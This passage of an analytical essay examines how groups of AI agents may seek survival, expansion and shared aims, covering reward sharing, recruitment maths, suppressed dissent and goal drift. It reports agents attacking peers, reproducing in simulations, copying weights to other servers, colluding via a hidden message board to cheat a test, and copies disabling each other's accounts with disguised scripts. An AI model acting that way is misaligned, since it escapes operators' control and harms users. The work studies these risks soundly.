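of its own reward. For three members this gives 3/5, as Willis and colleagues found, and for ten it gives 1/4. The weight on each colleague's payoff stays at a third, but there are more colleagues to pay. The contract can be cheaper when each member affects only one other. In a version with three players arranged in a circle, each could keep 3/4 by paying only the player whose choice affected it.

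### Equal peers that learn together

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, drop the restriction to two agents and the fast learner. Up to seven agents with equal abilities learn at the same time. One environment contains patches of apples that grow back unless an agent picks the last apple in a patch. Each apple goes to the agent that picks it, but slower regrowth hurts the whole group. Groups of two to four learned to leave enough apples, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and ended up with very little.

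The researchers then made each of seven selfish agents give a growing share of its rewards to the other six in equal parts. When each agent kept 33 per cent, an apple picked by a colleague was worth about a third as much to it as one of its own, and the group collected 295 apples on average. When each kept 29 per cent, a colleague's apple was worth about two fifths as much, and the group collected 540. The jump therefore came somewhere between those two values. In another environment, where agents had to stop picking apples to clean a polluted river, it came between two fifths and a half. One agent there became a full-time cleaner that picked nothing, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples.

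Agents that had first learned to be selfish needed the stronger incentive to cooperate. Agents that had only been trained alone learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards.

The agents coordinated poorly even after the conflict between them was removed. Seven cooperating agents collected fewer apples than one agent alone, and Willis and colleagues remark that the group would have done better if six had stood idle in a corner. In a third environment, sharing rewards slightly reduced their total reward, because selfish agents already had reason to cooperate. These experiments measure rewards instead of POWER, so they show when equal peers stop taking too much but not how much each would value control over the others.

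Experiments with language models come closer to a struggle for position. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had models play Port of Mars, a game in which the players need a shared port to survive but compete for individual points. The researchers made one player the leader and varied how much weight the leader gave to the others' results. Groups survived less often under leaders that gave those results more weight. Self-interested leaders exploited their position by urging everyone else to spend on the port while they collected points for themselves, and the port survived.

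*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found the opposite. Groups with only competitive leaders lasted 1 cycle on average, compared with 6 for groups with only prosocial leaders, and their total welfare was less than half as high. Self-interested leadership may be less harmful when the leader can score only while the group survives and can persuade others to maintain it. In both studies, the researchers chose the leaders' attitudes, so the results do not show which attitude a model would develop on its own.

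Models also mix cooperation with conflict in groups without leaders. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that in a simulation of up to 60 agents that needed energy to survive, GPT-4o agents often shared energy but occasionally attacked each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they shared less.

With three or more parties, a member can also reduce one colleague's power while trying only to help another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies gridworlds in which an assistant serves one user while a bystander pursues its own aims nearby. It compares the bystander's control over its surroundings with the control it has under a reference assistant. For example, an assistant that clears its user's path by pushing boxes into the bystander's path reduces the bystander's control without gaining anything for itself.

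## Expansion: resources, copies and recruits

When members compete for a fixed amount of computing time, one can gain only if another loses, but they can avoid this conflict if the group obtains more. A single agent can also seek more computing power, money and access to other systems, but a group can also add members, by copying an agent it already has or recruiting one from outside, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

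A new member gives a group both insurance and extra capacity. If all the others fail, it may still finish the job, and until then it can do work of its own. Spare members are useful for many different goals, so they also add to the group's POWER. A lone agent usually has to get insurance and capacity separately. More memory and faster processors let it do more, but they don't help if it makes a fatal mistake. It could start a copy of itself as insurance, but it would then no longer be a lone agent.

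### Members as insurance

Suppose again that a job needs only one success and that each member fails independently with probability p. The nth member then adds as much to the chance of success as its loss would take away. If the group values success at V and pays c for each member, it should add the nth member when

V·pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) > c

With p = 0.5 and c = 2, if success is worth 100 units, the fifth member adds 3.1 units and the sixth would add only 1.6, so the group stops at five. If success is worth 10,000 units, the twelfth member adds 2.4 and the thirteenth would add 1.2, so the group stops at twelve. Making success worth a hundred times more adds only seven members. Each doubling of the value adds one member, because each new member halves the chance that everyone fails.

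| Chance that a member fails | Cost of a member | Group size, V = 100 | Group size, V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 16 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 15 | 22 |

If safety is a group's only reason to recruit, the number of members it wants therefore grows slowly. Harder jobs require larger groups, but even then group size grows much more slowly than the stakes.

The limit disappears if members cost nothing, because each extra member still adds a little safety. The relevant cost, c, includes only what counts under the group's own goal. If the group runs copies on a stranger's servers and gives no weight to the stranger's bill, c may be close to zero even if the bill is large. A modest goal therefore leads to modest growth only if the group has to pay for its members.

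Shared faults change which members the group should want. Suppose a fault has a 5 per cent chance of disabling every copy at once. The group still stops at five or twelve copies. But with success worth 10,000 units, the group of twelve loses an average of 500 units to the fault, and a thirteenth copy would add only about 1 unit in total. An outside agent that also works half the time but doesn't share the fault would add about 250. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023) compares variety among AI agents to farmers planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field.

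However, a recruit may have a different goal and work against the group. In this example, recruiting has no benefit if the chance that the recruit would ruin the job is more than about 2.6 per cent. The group has to weigh this risk against the risk that copies will all fail together.

### Goals with no finishing point

The insurance calculation assumes that the group can finish its job. If the goal is instead to win as many games as possible, there is always work for another member. Suppose each member produces 10 units and uses 2. Each new member adds a net 8 units, so the group should keep growing as long as that remains true.

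Coordination can stop it. Members have to exchange messages, wait for each other and avoid doing the same work twice. If this costs 0.1 units for each pair of members, the nth member creates n − 1 new pairs and is worth adding when

10 − 2 − 0.1(n − 1) > 0

The group now stops growing at 80 members. If each member's output were worth a hundred times as much, it would stop at 9,980. The same hundredfold increase in stakes took the group with a single job from five members to twelve.

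Coordination can even use up more than extra members produce, as it did for the seven apple-picking agents in the experiments by Willis and colleagues. An orchestrator can reduce the coordination needed, because each newcomer then needs a link only to the orchestrator instead of to every other member. The group can keep growing until the orchestrator can't keep up. A group with an open-ended goal therefore has a reason to centralise, which brings back the single point of failure that its designers wanted to avoid.

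Goals that reward every additional unit of output are the most likely to make a group expand. "Prove this theorem" gives a group reason to stop at some point, while "prove as many theorems as possible" may not. A designer who wants a small group can give it a job with a clear end and charge its budget for each member. Neither measure is enough alone, since a group with a finite job still has reason to keep adding copies in case some fail, if copies are free.

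### Rivals that draw on one pool

Agents with separate goals can take more than agents with a shared goal would. Suppose three agents send jobs to the same server, and each job slows all the others. When X jobs are running, each is worth 12 − X units. Agents with a shared goal would run two jobs each, so each of the six jobs would be worth 6 units, for a total of 36.

An agent that values only its own jobs would gain by running four while the others run two, because it would get 16 units instead of 12. When all three agents act this way, they settle at three jobs each, where none can gain by changing its number alone. The nine jobs are worth 3 units each, for a total of 27. The rivals use 50% more of the server than the united group but get 25% less value from it. With eleven rivals, the total falls to 11 units.

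*Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, warns of cases like this, in which agents pursue their own goals rationally but produce a result none of them wants. Partial concern for the group helps. If each of the three agents gave the others' results half as much weight as its own, they would run seven jobs between them and get 35 units.

Rivals can also compete by adding members. Suppose two teams divide 100 units of computing time in proportion to how many agents each has, and running each agent takes 2 units from its team's share. With one agent each, both teams get 50 units. A team that adds a second agent gets two-thirds of the pool, so the other team has a reason to add more too. Extra agents remain worthwhile until each team has 12. Both teams then still get 50 units, but each team's agents use 24 of them. With ten teams, the agents would use about 90 of the 100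 units. One team with the whole pool would run only as many agents as the work required.

This pressure to expand does not depend on how much useful work the extra agents do, because they mainly take computing time from the other team. It also doesn't arise within a group whose members fully share a goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents with their own objectives from a "coordinated hive-mind". A planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to write one program count as a hive-mind, even though they have different roles.

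Where agents do have separate objectives, Lee and colleagues suggest that the platform could use priority queues or cap what each can take. In the example, a cap on each team would end the race, since extra agents would bring a team nothing. With a cap on each agent, a team could still get more by adding agents. A cap on each team works only if a team can't pass itself off as several.

### Growth by selection

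Groups can become larger and more common even if none of them has a reason to grow. Suppose two kinds of group do the same work equally well, but one kind adds 10 per cent to its membership each week and the other adds 5 per cent, perhaps because a default setting starts an extra helper. If the faster-growing kind begins with 1 per cent of all agents, it will have about 10 per cent after one year and 56 per cent after two.

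A group that stops at five members because it has enough insurance can become rare in the same way. After a few years, most of the groups running might be expansionary, even if most goals favour small groups.

Hendrycks builds a broader argument on this process, using the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None requires genes or biological reproduction. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three, because companies will adapt agents to different uses, base new versions on old ones and copy the designs that succeed. Similarly, Google's Chrome browser did so well that Microsoft built its own newer browser on the same underlying technology.

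Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so a company that uses the first agent may outcompete a company that uses the second. Agents that gain power or resist being switched off may spread for the same reason. The change could be fast, because software can go through many generations within one human generation.

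Selection within a group does not necessarily make the group larger. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate with them sooner. The behaviour spreads because the killers have more cubs of their own, even though it causes an estimated quarter of cub deaths. Similarly, an agent that used the group's budget to copy itself could become more common within the group while the group got less done.

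The strongest reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a minimal definition that also covers processes very unlike evolution in the wild. AI companies borrow improvements from each other, so designs don't form separate lines of descent. Engineers can also make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Most importantly, people decide which systems to keep and copy. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. Even ruthless competition between companies may still produce docile agents if customers want them.

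Much of the disagreement is about who controls copying. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They also warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. This seems right in principle, since a virus spreads without any intelligence. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In the Potter study, models copied another model's weights to a different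 server, but full self-replication would also require finding a computer, starting the copy and keeping it running.

The domestication reply works best when a company decides how many agents to run and can see how they behave. A breeder can select only for visible traits, and Hendrycks points out that an AI system may spread by merely appearing useful. Breeding can also produce traits nobody chose, such as the OpenAI agents' habit of improvising their own channels.

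People also have less direct control when an orchestrator starts other agents by itself. They can still limit the group's total size if the orchestrator has a fixed budget that it can't renew. The agents may then decide how to divide that budget, but they can't expand the group beyond what it allows.

### Reproduction in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami tested whether language models would multiply if they could. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1. An agent gained 50 units from each energy source it reached, could use 150 units to create another agent, and died when its energy ran out.

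In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini had abundant energy and could not attack each other or share. Nobody told them to reproduce, but their number grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while a substantial minority first built up larger reserves. The growth made the experiment so expensive that the researchers ran it with only this model. The agents' prompt did not mention the cost, so they had no reason to limit their numbers because of it.

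Masumori and Ikegami see signs of an intrinsic reproductive drive, but their experiment shows only that the model will reproduce when given the option. The prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible next actions and showed each agent its descendants and how many steps it had survived. Even an agent that chose among the six actions at random would reproduce fairly often once it had enough energy, and so would its descendants. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk but made no such comparison for reproduction.

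Models also differed from each other when the researchers capped the population at 60. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often, then settled in the richest areas once they had plenty of energy and had reached the cap. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough. GPT-4.1-mini's behavior looks more like a drive that can be satisfied, although GPT-4o's exploration may be a habit rather than a search for more resources.

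To study extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it weakened when the threat was only part of a game. But the agent's need for energy was the same in both versions, so the result also shows that framing can strongly affect behaviour. The rates are all multiples of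 one-sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six to one in six, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

### A town that can raise new residents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with 25 residents running on GPT-4o. Each resident needed about one unit of cash a day, and the town's three factories together could produce at most 25 units a day. Residents could share cash, merge factories or attack each other. They could also pay to "raise" a new resident, who would then send them part of its wages.

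A factory with capacity C and n workers produced

C/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

units a day, which it divided equally among them. Output levels off as workers join. The researchers cite work by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy on coordination costs in support of this. For example, a factory with a capacity of 10 produces 5.0 units with six workers and 8.6 with twelve, but each worker's share falls from 0.83 to 0.72. The resident who raises a newcomer receives part of its wages, while the newcomer's co-workers receive smaller shares. A member can therefore profit from the group's growth at its colleagues' expense.

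The researchers gave residents prompts that emphasised or rejected one of ten human values, such as power, tradition or benevolence. GPT-5 then labelled the residents' behaviour in three-day sections of the logs. It counted an act as self-preservation if its main purpose was to avoid an immediate danger such as starvation, and as power-seeking if the resident sought more control or resources than it needed to survive in the short term. The same attack could count as either, depending on whether the attacker was already secure.

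This distinction is useful but can be hard to apply. In one case that the researchers present as self-preservation, the resident wanted cash "to survive and increase my strength". The researchers found no errors when they checked 30 sections by hand, but they acknowledge that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents it labelled.

Prompts that emphasised power increased power-seeking and betrayal most, which is unsurprising because they told residents to pursue dominance and described strength as the basis of survival. All residents, whatever their values, were also told that more cash would improve their chances in attacks and that they must never step out of character. The results therefore show what GPT-4o does when a prompt connects wealth with strength and survival, but are much weaker evidence of what goals it would pursue without those instructions.

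Emphasis on power also correlated with more cooperation (0.67). But the researchers counted proposals for joint attacks as cooperation, so cooperating could mean working with one colleague to destroy another.

When all residents valued power, the town's population stayed low. A successful attack removed the victim from the town and gave its cash to the attacker, so a member could gain resources by making the group smaller. Towns whose residents rejected power did not grow either, because the residents enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand. Residents that rejected tradition accepted newcomers more readily, and their town grew quickly at first. Towns that rejected benevolence soon collapsed.

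Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many residents a stable town could lose before it tended to collapse. The estimate was 19 with no added values, 5.4 when residents rejected benevolence, 11.2 when they rejected power, and 21.4 when they rejected tradition. Values affected population in similar ways in tests with a Mistral model. However, the main comparisons rest on three runs per condition, and the exact figures depend on the model and the town's rules.

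Lee and colleagues argue that existing simulations have only some of the features of a real society of agents. The main gap for studying expansion is that neither simulation gave its agents one fully shared goal and let them choose how many members to pay for. An experiment that did both could give one group a single job and another an open-ended one, then raise the value of success a hundredfold. If the agents weighed costs and benefits as in the calculations, the first group would add a few members, and the second would keep growing until coordination became too expensive.

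## Keeping the shared aim: agreement, dissent and drift

A lone agent keeps its goal by resisting attempts to change it. A group can lose its aim even if every member does this, because members leave and their replacements may understand the aim differently. To keep a shared aim, members have to keep each other in agreement, which gives them reason to correct, work around or exclude a member that dissents.

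Correcting dissenters can be a good way to prevent drift. Suppose each member of a group runs for a day and then passes the aim on to its replacement, and 1 per cent of handovers garble it. If the aim passes down a single line of members, the chance that it survives 50 handovers is just over 60 per cent. If three members hold the aim, and each day their replacements all adopt the majority's version, the chance rises to 98.5 per cent, provided the errors are independent.

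When three agents protect a shared aim by majority vote, the vote preserves whatever aim the group had at the start. If the developer made a mistake in that aim and one member notices, the other two outvote that member just as they would outvote one whose copy of the aim was garbled. A lone agent could also store its goal in three places, but members of a group can notice that something is wrong with the goal, which stored copies can't do. Cross-checking relies on members to object when others go wrong, so a group that corrects every dissenter loses much of that protection.

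### Objections to the plan and objections to the aim

Members who share a goal have good reason to listen to a colleague who thinks their plan won't work. If the group would lose 2 units of value by pausing to check and 50 from an undetected mistake, they should check whenever the objection has more than a 4 per cent chance of being right.

An objection to the aim itself is different. A group whose only aim is to raise a bank's lending profits might have a member that objects to charging poor customers hidden fees. If the fees earn 50 units, dropping them loses 50 units by the group's own measure and gains nothing, however sound the objection is. A group that aims to protect customers' data would reason the same way about a member that wanted to leak it, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in a web page. In that case, the developer would want the group to ignore the dissenter.

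Agents also find it hard to tell a useful warning from a misleading one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 was still right about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

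In the other test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual members held other facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Making agents more suspicious of a lone source would help in the test with the liar but worsen results in this one, so Anthropic doubts that just making agents more or less trusting can solve both problems.

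A group could instead require a minimum number of objections before it stops work. The table shows results for a hypothetical group of ten members who judge independently. Each member has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a real problem and a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm.

| Objections needed | Real problems caught | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 18% |
| 2 | 85% | 1.6% |
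| 3 | 62% | 0.1% |

Requiring two objections fails as a compromise if the members have divided the work so that only one of them can see the problem, because nobody else will second that member's objection. Role separation makes this more likely.

### Dissent that members keep to themselves

A group may never have to overrule a dissenter if the dissenter stays quiet. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a team that has to choose between a right and a wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees repeats the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer as its own view with probability a. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them to the right answer. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the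 number of agents with the right view changes each round by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The team loses ca through agents that give in and gains (1 − c)γ through agents that speak up. The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below

c* = γ/(γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 30 per cent of the time, the correct minority grows by 27 per cent a round. If they hide it 80 per cent of the time, it shrinks by 28 per cent, and the team settles on the wrong answer.

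Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models and found that teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their own threshold. Agents withheld more dissent when prompts valued cohesion and less when prompts asked for honesty. Models that reason before they answer voiced disagreement more often, but they also tended to adopt the majority's answer in private, which lowered the threshold. When the researchers forced agents running on four models never to withhold dissent, only GPT-4o mini improved, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

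The researchers measured an agent's private view by asking it separately and telling it that nobody would see the answer, but they don't claim that the answer is what the model believes. Prompts can also create the gap between private and public views. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55 to 65 per cent of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but the prompt had assigned most of them a private objection and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

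Some of the suppressed disagreement may be visible inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that gave in to a scripted majority still represented a premise of their original answer while stating the majority's. A monitor might use this signal to detect warnings that agents had not voiced. But the signal mostly vanished when a coordinator ordered every agent to give a particular answer regardless of what it thought. Across four models, readings fell from 0.48–0.79 to 0–0.25. An agent under orders may never work out its own answer, so a monitor can't assume that a low reading means agreement.

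*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests a simpler check, which is to compare how often an agent criticises work when it is alone and when it is in a group. It also proposes counting how many dissenting points the group ignores.

### The AI Organizations study

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of teams and single agents. Both used the same model and did the same 12 tasks, in which better business results tended to conflict with ethics. Nobody told the agents in the main experiment to behave badly.

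The researchers gave a simulated consultancy ten tasks based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the consultants' discussion before writing its own proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's changes. One was to build a news recommender that had to attract views without promoting misinformation, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to develop a policy for treating possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the lowest cost without missing cases.

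Seven AI models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, using one set of criteria from consulting competitions and another from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams, nearly half the scale. Teams scored higher on business value.

The Loan Profit task illustrates what the scores mean. A bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minority communities were especially profitable. The single agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed using low-income postcodes to find customers and offering them automatic refinancing, and it added paperwork to defend the plan against regulators. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that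 the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Refusals explain part of the difference, because they scored very high on ethics and single agents refused more often. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The business scores are harder to interpret because graders had to check whether a proposal addressed the client's problem rather than an easier or more ethical one, so an agent that refused lost business points almost by definition.

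Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so people saw a smaller but still large gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists.

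### Other models, structures and attempted remedies

The gap depended heavily on the model. The table gives the difference in ethics scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents in the consultancy and on the sepsis task. On the news task, it improved both equally, so teams remained just as far behind. The averages do not show that Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced very unethical proposals on two of the consultancy tasks.

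The gaps between teams and single agents were about as large for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. With GPT-5 Mini, single agents were more effective than teams, whose members often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded those models against OpenAI's published rules. Under those rules, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, with a gap of 1.4 points on the lending task. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

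The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat and random structures. Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both business and ethics scores. The agents' prompts mattered more. Replacing even a few ordinary members with agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics scores without a matching gain in business value.

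Better training of the individual model was therefore the most successful remedy, but it didn't work on every task. Coders in the software teams had to approve each other's work, but this did not prevent the problem. Shen and colleagues left dedicated monitor agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work.

### How the constraint disappeared

The researchers read the agents' transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. Dividing the work is part of the explanation. When a manager split a job into subtasks, any requirement it left out of the subtasks tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected finances did their part without considering them. A single agent saw the whole problem and nearly always discussed its ethics.

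In one run of the news task, an agent on the team wrote that the system should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 articles the team's system recommended, 88 per cent were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent's system. The team's articles also drew more views, at 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The coding agent may simply have misunderstood its job. A comment in the code gives misleading articles higher "priority", which would make sense if the agent was trying to list articles for moderators to check.

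The other part of the explanation is that objections were ignored, weak or never made. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later emails. Some agents that recognised a problem only added caveats or compliance paperwork to the plan. In the software team, one coder that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not point out that the two conflicted.

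To see how these problems combine, suppose each of eight agents has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an ethical problem, but only one objection in five changes the proposal. The team then has a 39 per cent chance of fixing the problem. A single agent that notices it 90 per cent of the time and always acts on it does far better. To match that agent, the team would have to act on more than four in five objections.

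The willing agents may have excluded the objectors because their emails didn't help with the task, rather than to defend the group's aim. An agent that needs sales figures can't use an email about fairness, and it might also stop writing to a colleague that kept sending it weather reports. An experimenter could test this by adding members that send harmless but irrelevant emails and comparing how quickly the others drop them and the objectors. If the objectors were dropped faster, that would be evidence of a reaction to dissent itself. The transcript analysis is also qualitative, so it doesn't establish how often exclusion happened or how much of the gap it caused.

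The study measures whether agents keep to a specification of good behaviour. It doesn't measure whether a team tries to survive or expand, because no one threatened the teams with shutdown or let them add members. It also doesn't show a team adopting a goal of its own. The teams pursued the client's goal but lost a constraint on how to achieve it, which is a serious failure but not an instrumental drive.

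### Exclusion by force and drift through recruitment

Members can exclude each other more forcefully when they control each other's access. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. The copies assumed that someone was obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts, some of them disguised, that repeatedly shut down each other's programs.

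Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, though in some of them one copy had first locked out the others. These agents defended separate assignments, so they had no shared aim to preserve, but the experiment shows how readily an agent may treat another agent's different instructions as sabotage. A group with a shared aim could make the same mistake about a member whose instructions include a safety rule that the others lack.

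A group can also become more uniform without excluding anyone, if agents that would object are less likely to join. For example, if a fifth of agents would object to an aim, and a tenth of the objectors join compared with half of the others, objectors make up about 5 per cent of the group. Something like this may have happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. He thinks this may explain why, as of August 2026, there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the group. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

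Anderson also argues that such groups will drift towards more ambitious goals. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, so large goals should spread more easily than small ones. Groups with persistent goals are also more likely to survive attempts to remove them. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another.

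The argument is plausible, but Anderson himself calls the drift within a group speculative and the evidence from the incident mixed. The agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test, and it isn't clear that ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones once an agent has proposed them. Agents may also object more to an ambitious goal, and whether their objections stop it depends on how the group treats dissent.

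### When survival displaces the purpose

Human organisations have often drifted from their aims. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even parties committed to democracy end up controlled by a few leaders. Thousands of members can't decide everything together, so they delegate, and the leaders gain skills and information that the others lack. He also argued that leaders begin to treat the organisation as an end in itself. Officials of a revolutionary party, for example, may avoid anything that could get it banned, because a ban would destroy what they have built.

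Philip Selznick described another route in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. This American agency built dams and promoted farming in a poor region. It needed local allies, so it gave established farming organisations influence over its agricultural programme. Their support helped protect the agency, but its policies shifted towards their interests and away from some of its original aims.

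An organisation can even continue after achieving its purpose. An American foundation set up in 1938 to fight polio turned to birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had brought the disease under control. It already had volunteers and a way to raise money, and most people would probably approve of the new purpose. A group of AI agents that finished its job and chose a new one for itself would worry its operators more, however useful the new job was.

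Delegation carries over to AI groups most directly. A coordinator knows more than the agents it directs and chooses which messages to pass on, even if it has no ambition. Dependence on outsiders also carries over. A group that gets its computing budget from users or another company's platform has an instrumental reason to adjust its work to please them. Hammond and colleagues add diffused accountability, a familiar problem in large organisations, where it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm that many members helped to cause.

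The party officials Michels studied had often been manual workers, and they stood to lose their income and status if the party dissolved. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so if its only goal is to finish the job, it loses nothing when the group closes down afterwards. Any pressure to keep the group going would have to come from something else, such as an open-ended goal or a learned reluctance to see other agents shut down.

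Operators of AI groups can also restate the original aim and its limits in every prompt, which no party can do. Restating them might have helped the narrow specialists in Shen and colleagues' teams, whose subtasks often left out the ethical constraint.

Dissenters are probably worse off in a group of AI agents than in a group of people. A person whose colleagues stop replying can resign, go to a journalist or sue, and others may remember years later that the warning was right. Anthropic points out that agents have no courts, reputations or colleagues with long memories to support them. If an agent's run ends before a person reads its warning, the warning may have no effect.

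Michels's rule has exceptions. In 1956, Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office. Leaders earned little more than the printers they represented, so they had less to lose in an election than most union officials did. Replacing a coordinator should be easier still in an AI group, because the agent has no income to lose. A developer could also appoint two coordinators, each able to write to every member and to a person outside the group, so that neither alone could cut off an objector. The simulated consultancy would be a good place to test this by counting how many objections reach the final proposal with one coordinator and with two.

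## Which agents and which groups can pursue these aims

An agent can pursue survival or expansion for instrumental reasons only if it meets four conditions: its goal must concern the future, it must have a model of what will happen to that goal if the agent stops operating, it must be able to plan, and at least one of its possible actions must change the outcome. A thermostat does nothing to guard its own power supply because it only reacts to the temperature and cannot consider what would happen to the room if someone unplugged it.

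Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for each step it runs, and an engineer will switch it off after the present step unless it spends 5 units to prevent this. If its discount factor is γ, all its later earnings are worth γ/(1 − γ) to it now. That is 1 unit when γ is 0.5, 9 units when it is 0.9 and 99 units when it is 0.99. The robot therefore resists only if γ is above about 0.83. If resistance would work only one time in ten, γ has to be above 0.98. More generally, an agent has reason to act when

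kL > c

where L is how much it expects its goal to lose if it stops, k is how far the action lowers the chance of that, and c is what the action costs by the agent's own values. L is zero if the goal ends today, or if a colleague will finish the work just as well. k is zero if nothing the agent does can affect the shutdown. An agent that can't plan may also miss an action that would help. For example, if it takes three steps to cancel the shutdown and the agent looks only two steps ahead, it sees the cost and never the benefit.

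To pursue the group's survival or growth, an agent must also know that the group exists and have some way to affect it. An agent that translates one chapter of a book without knowing that nine others are translating the rest can't aim to keep all ten running, however intelligent it is.

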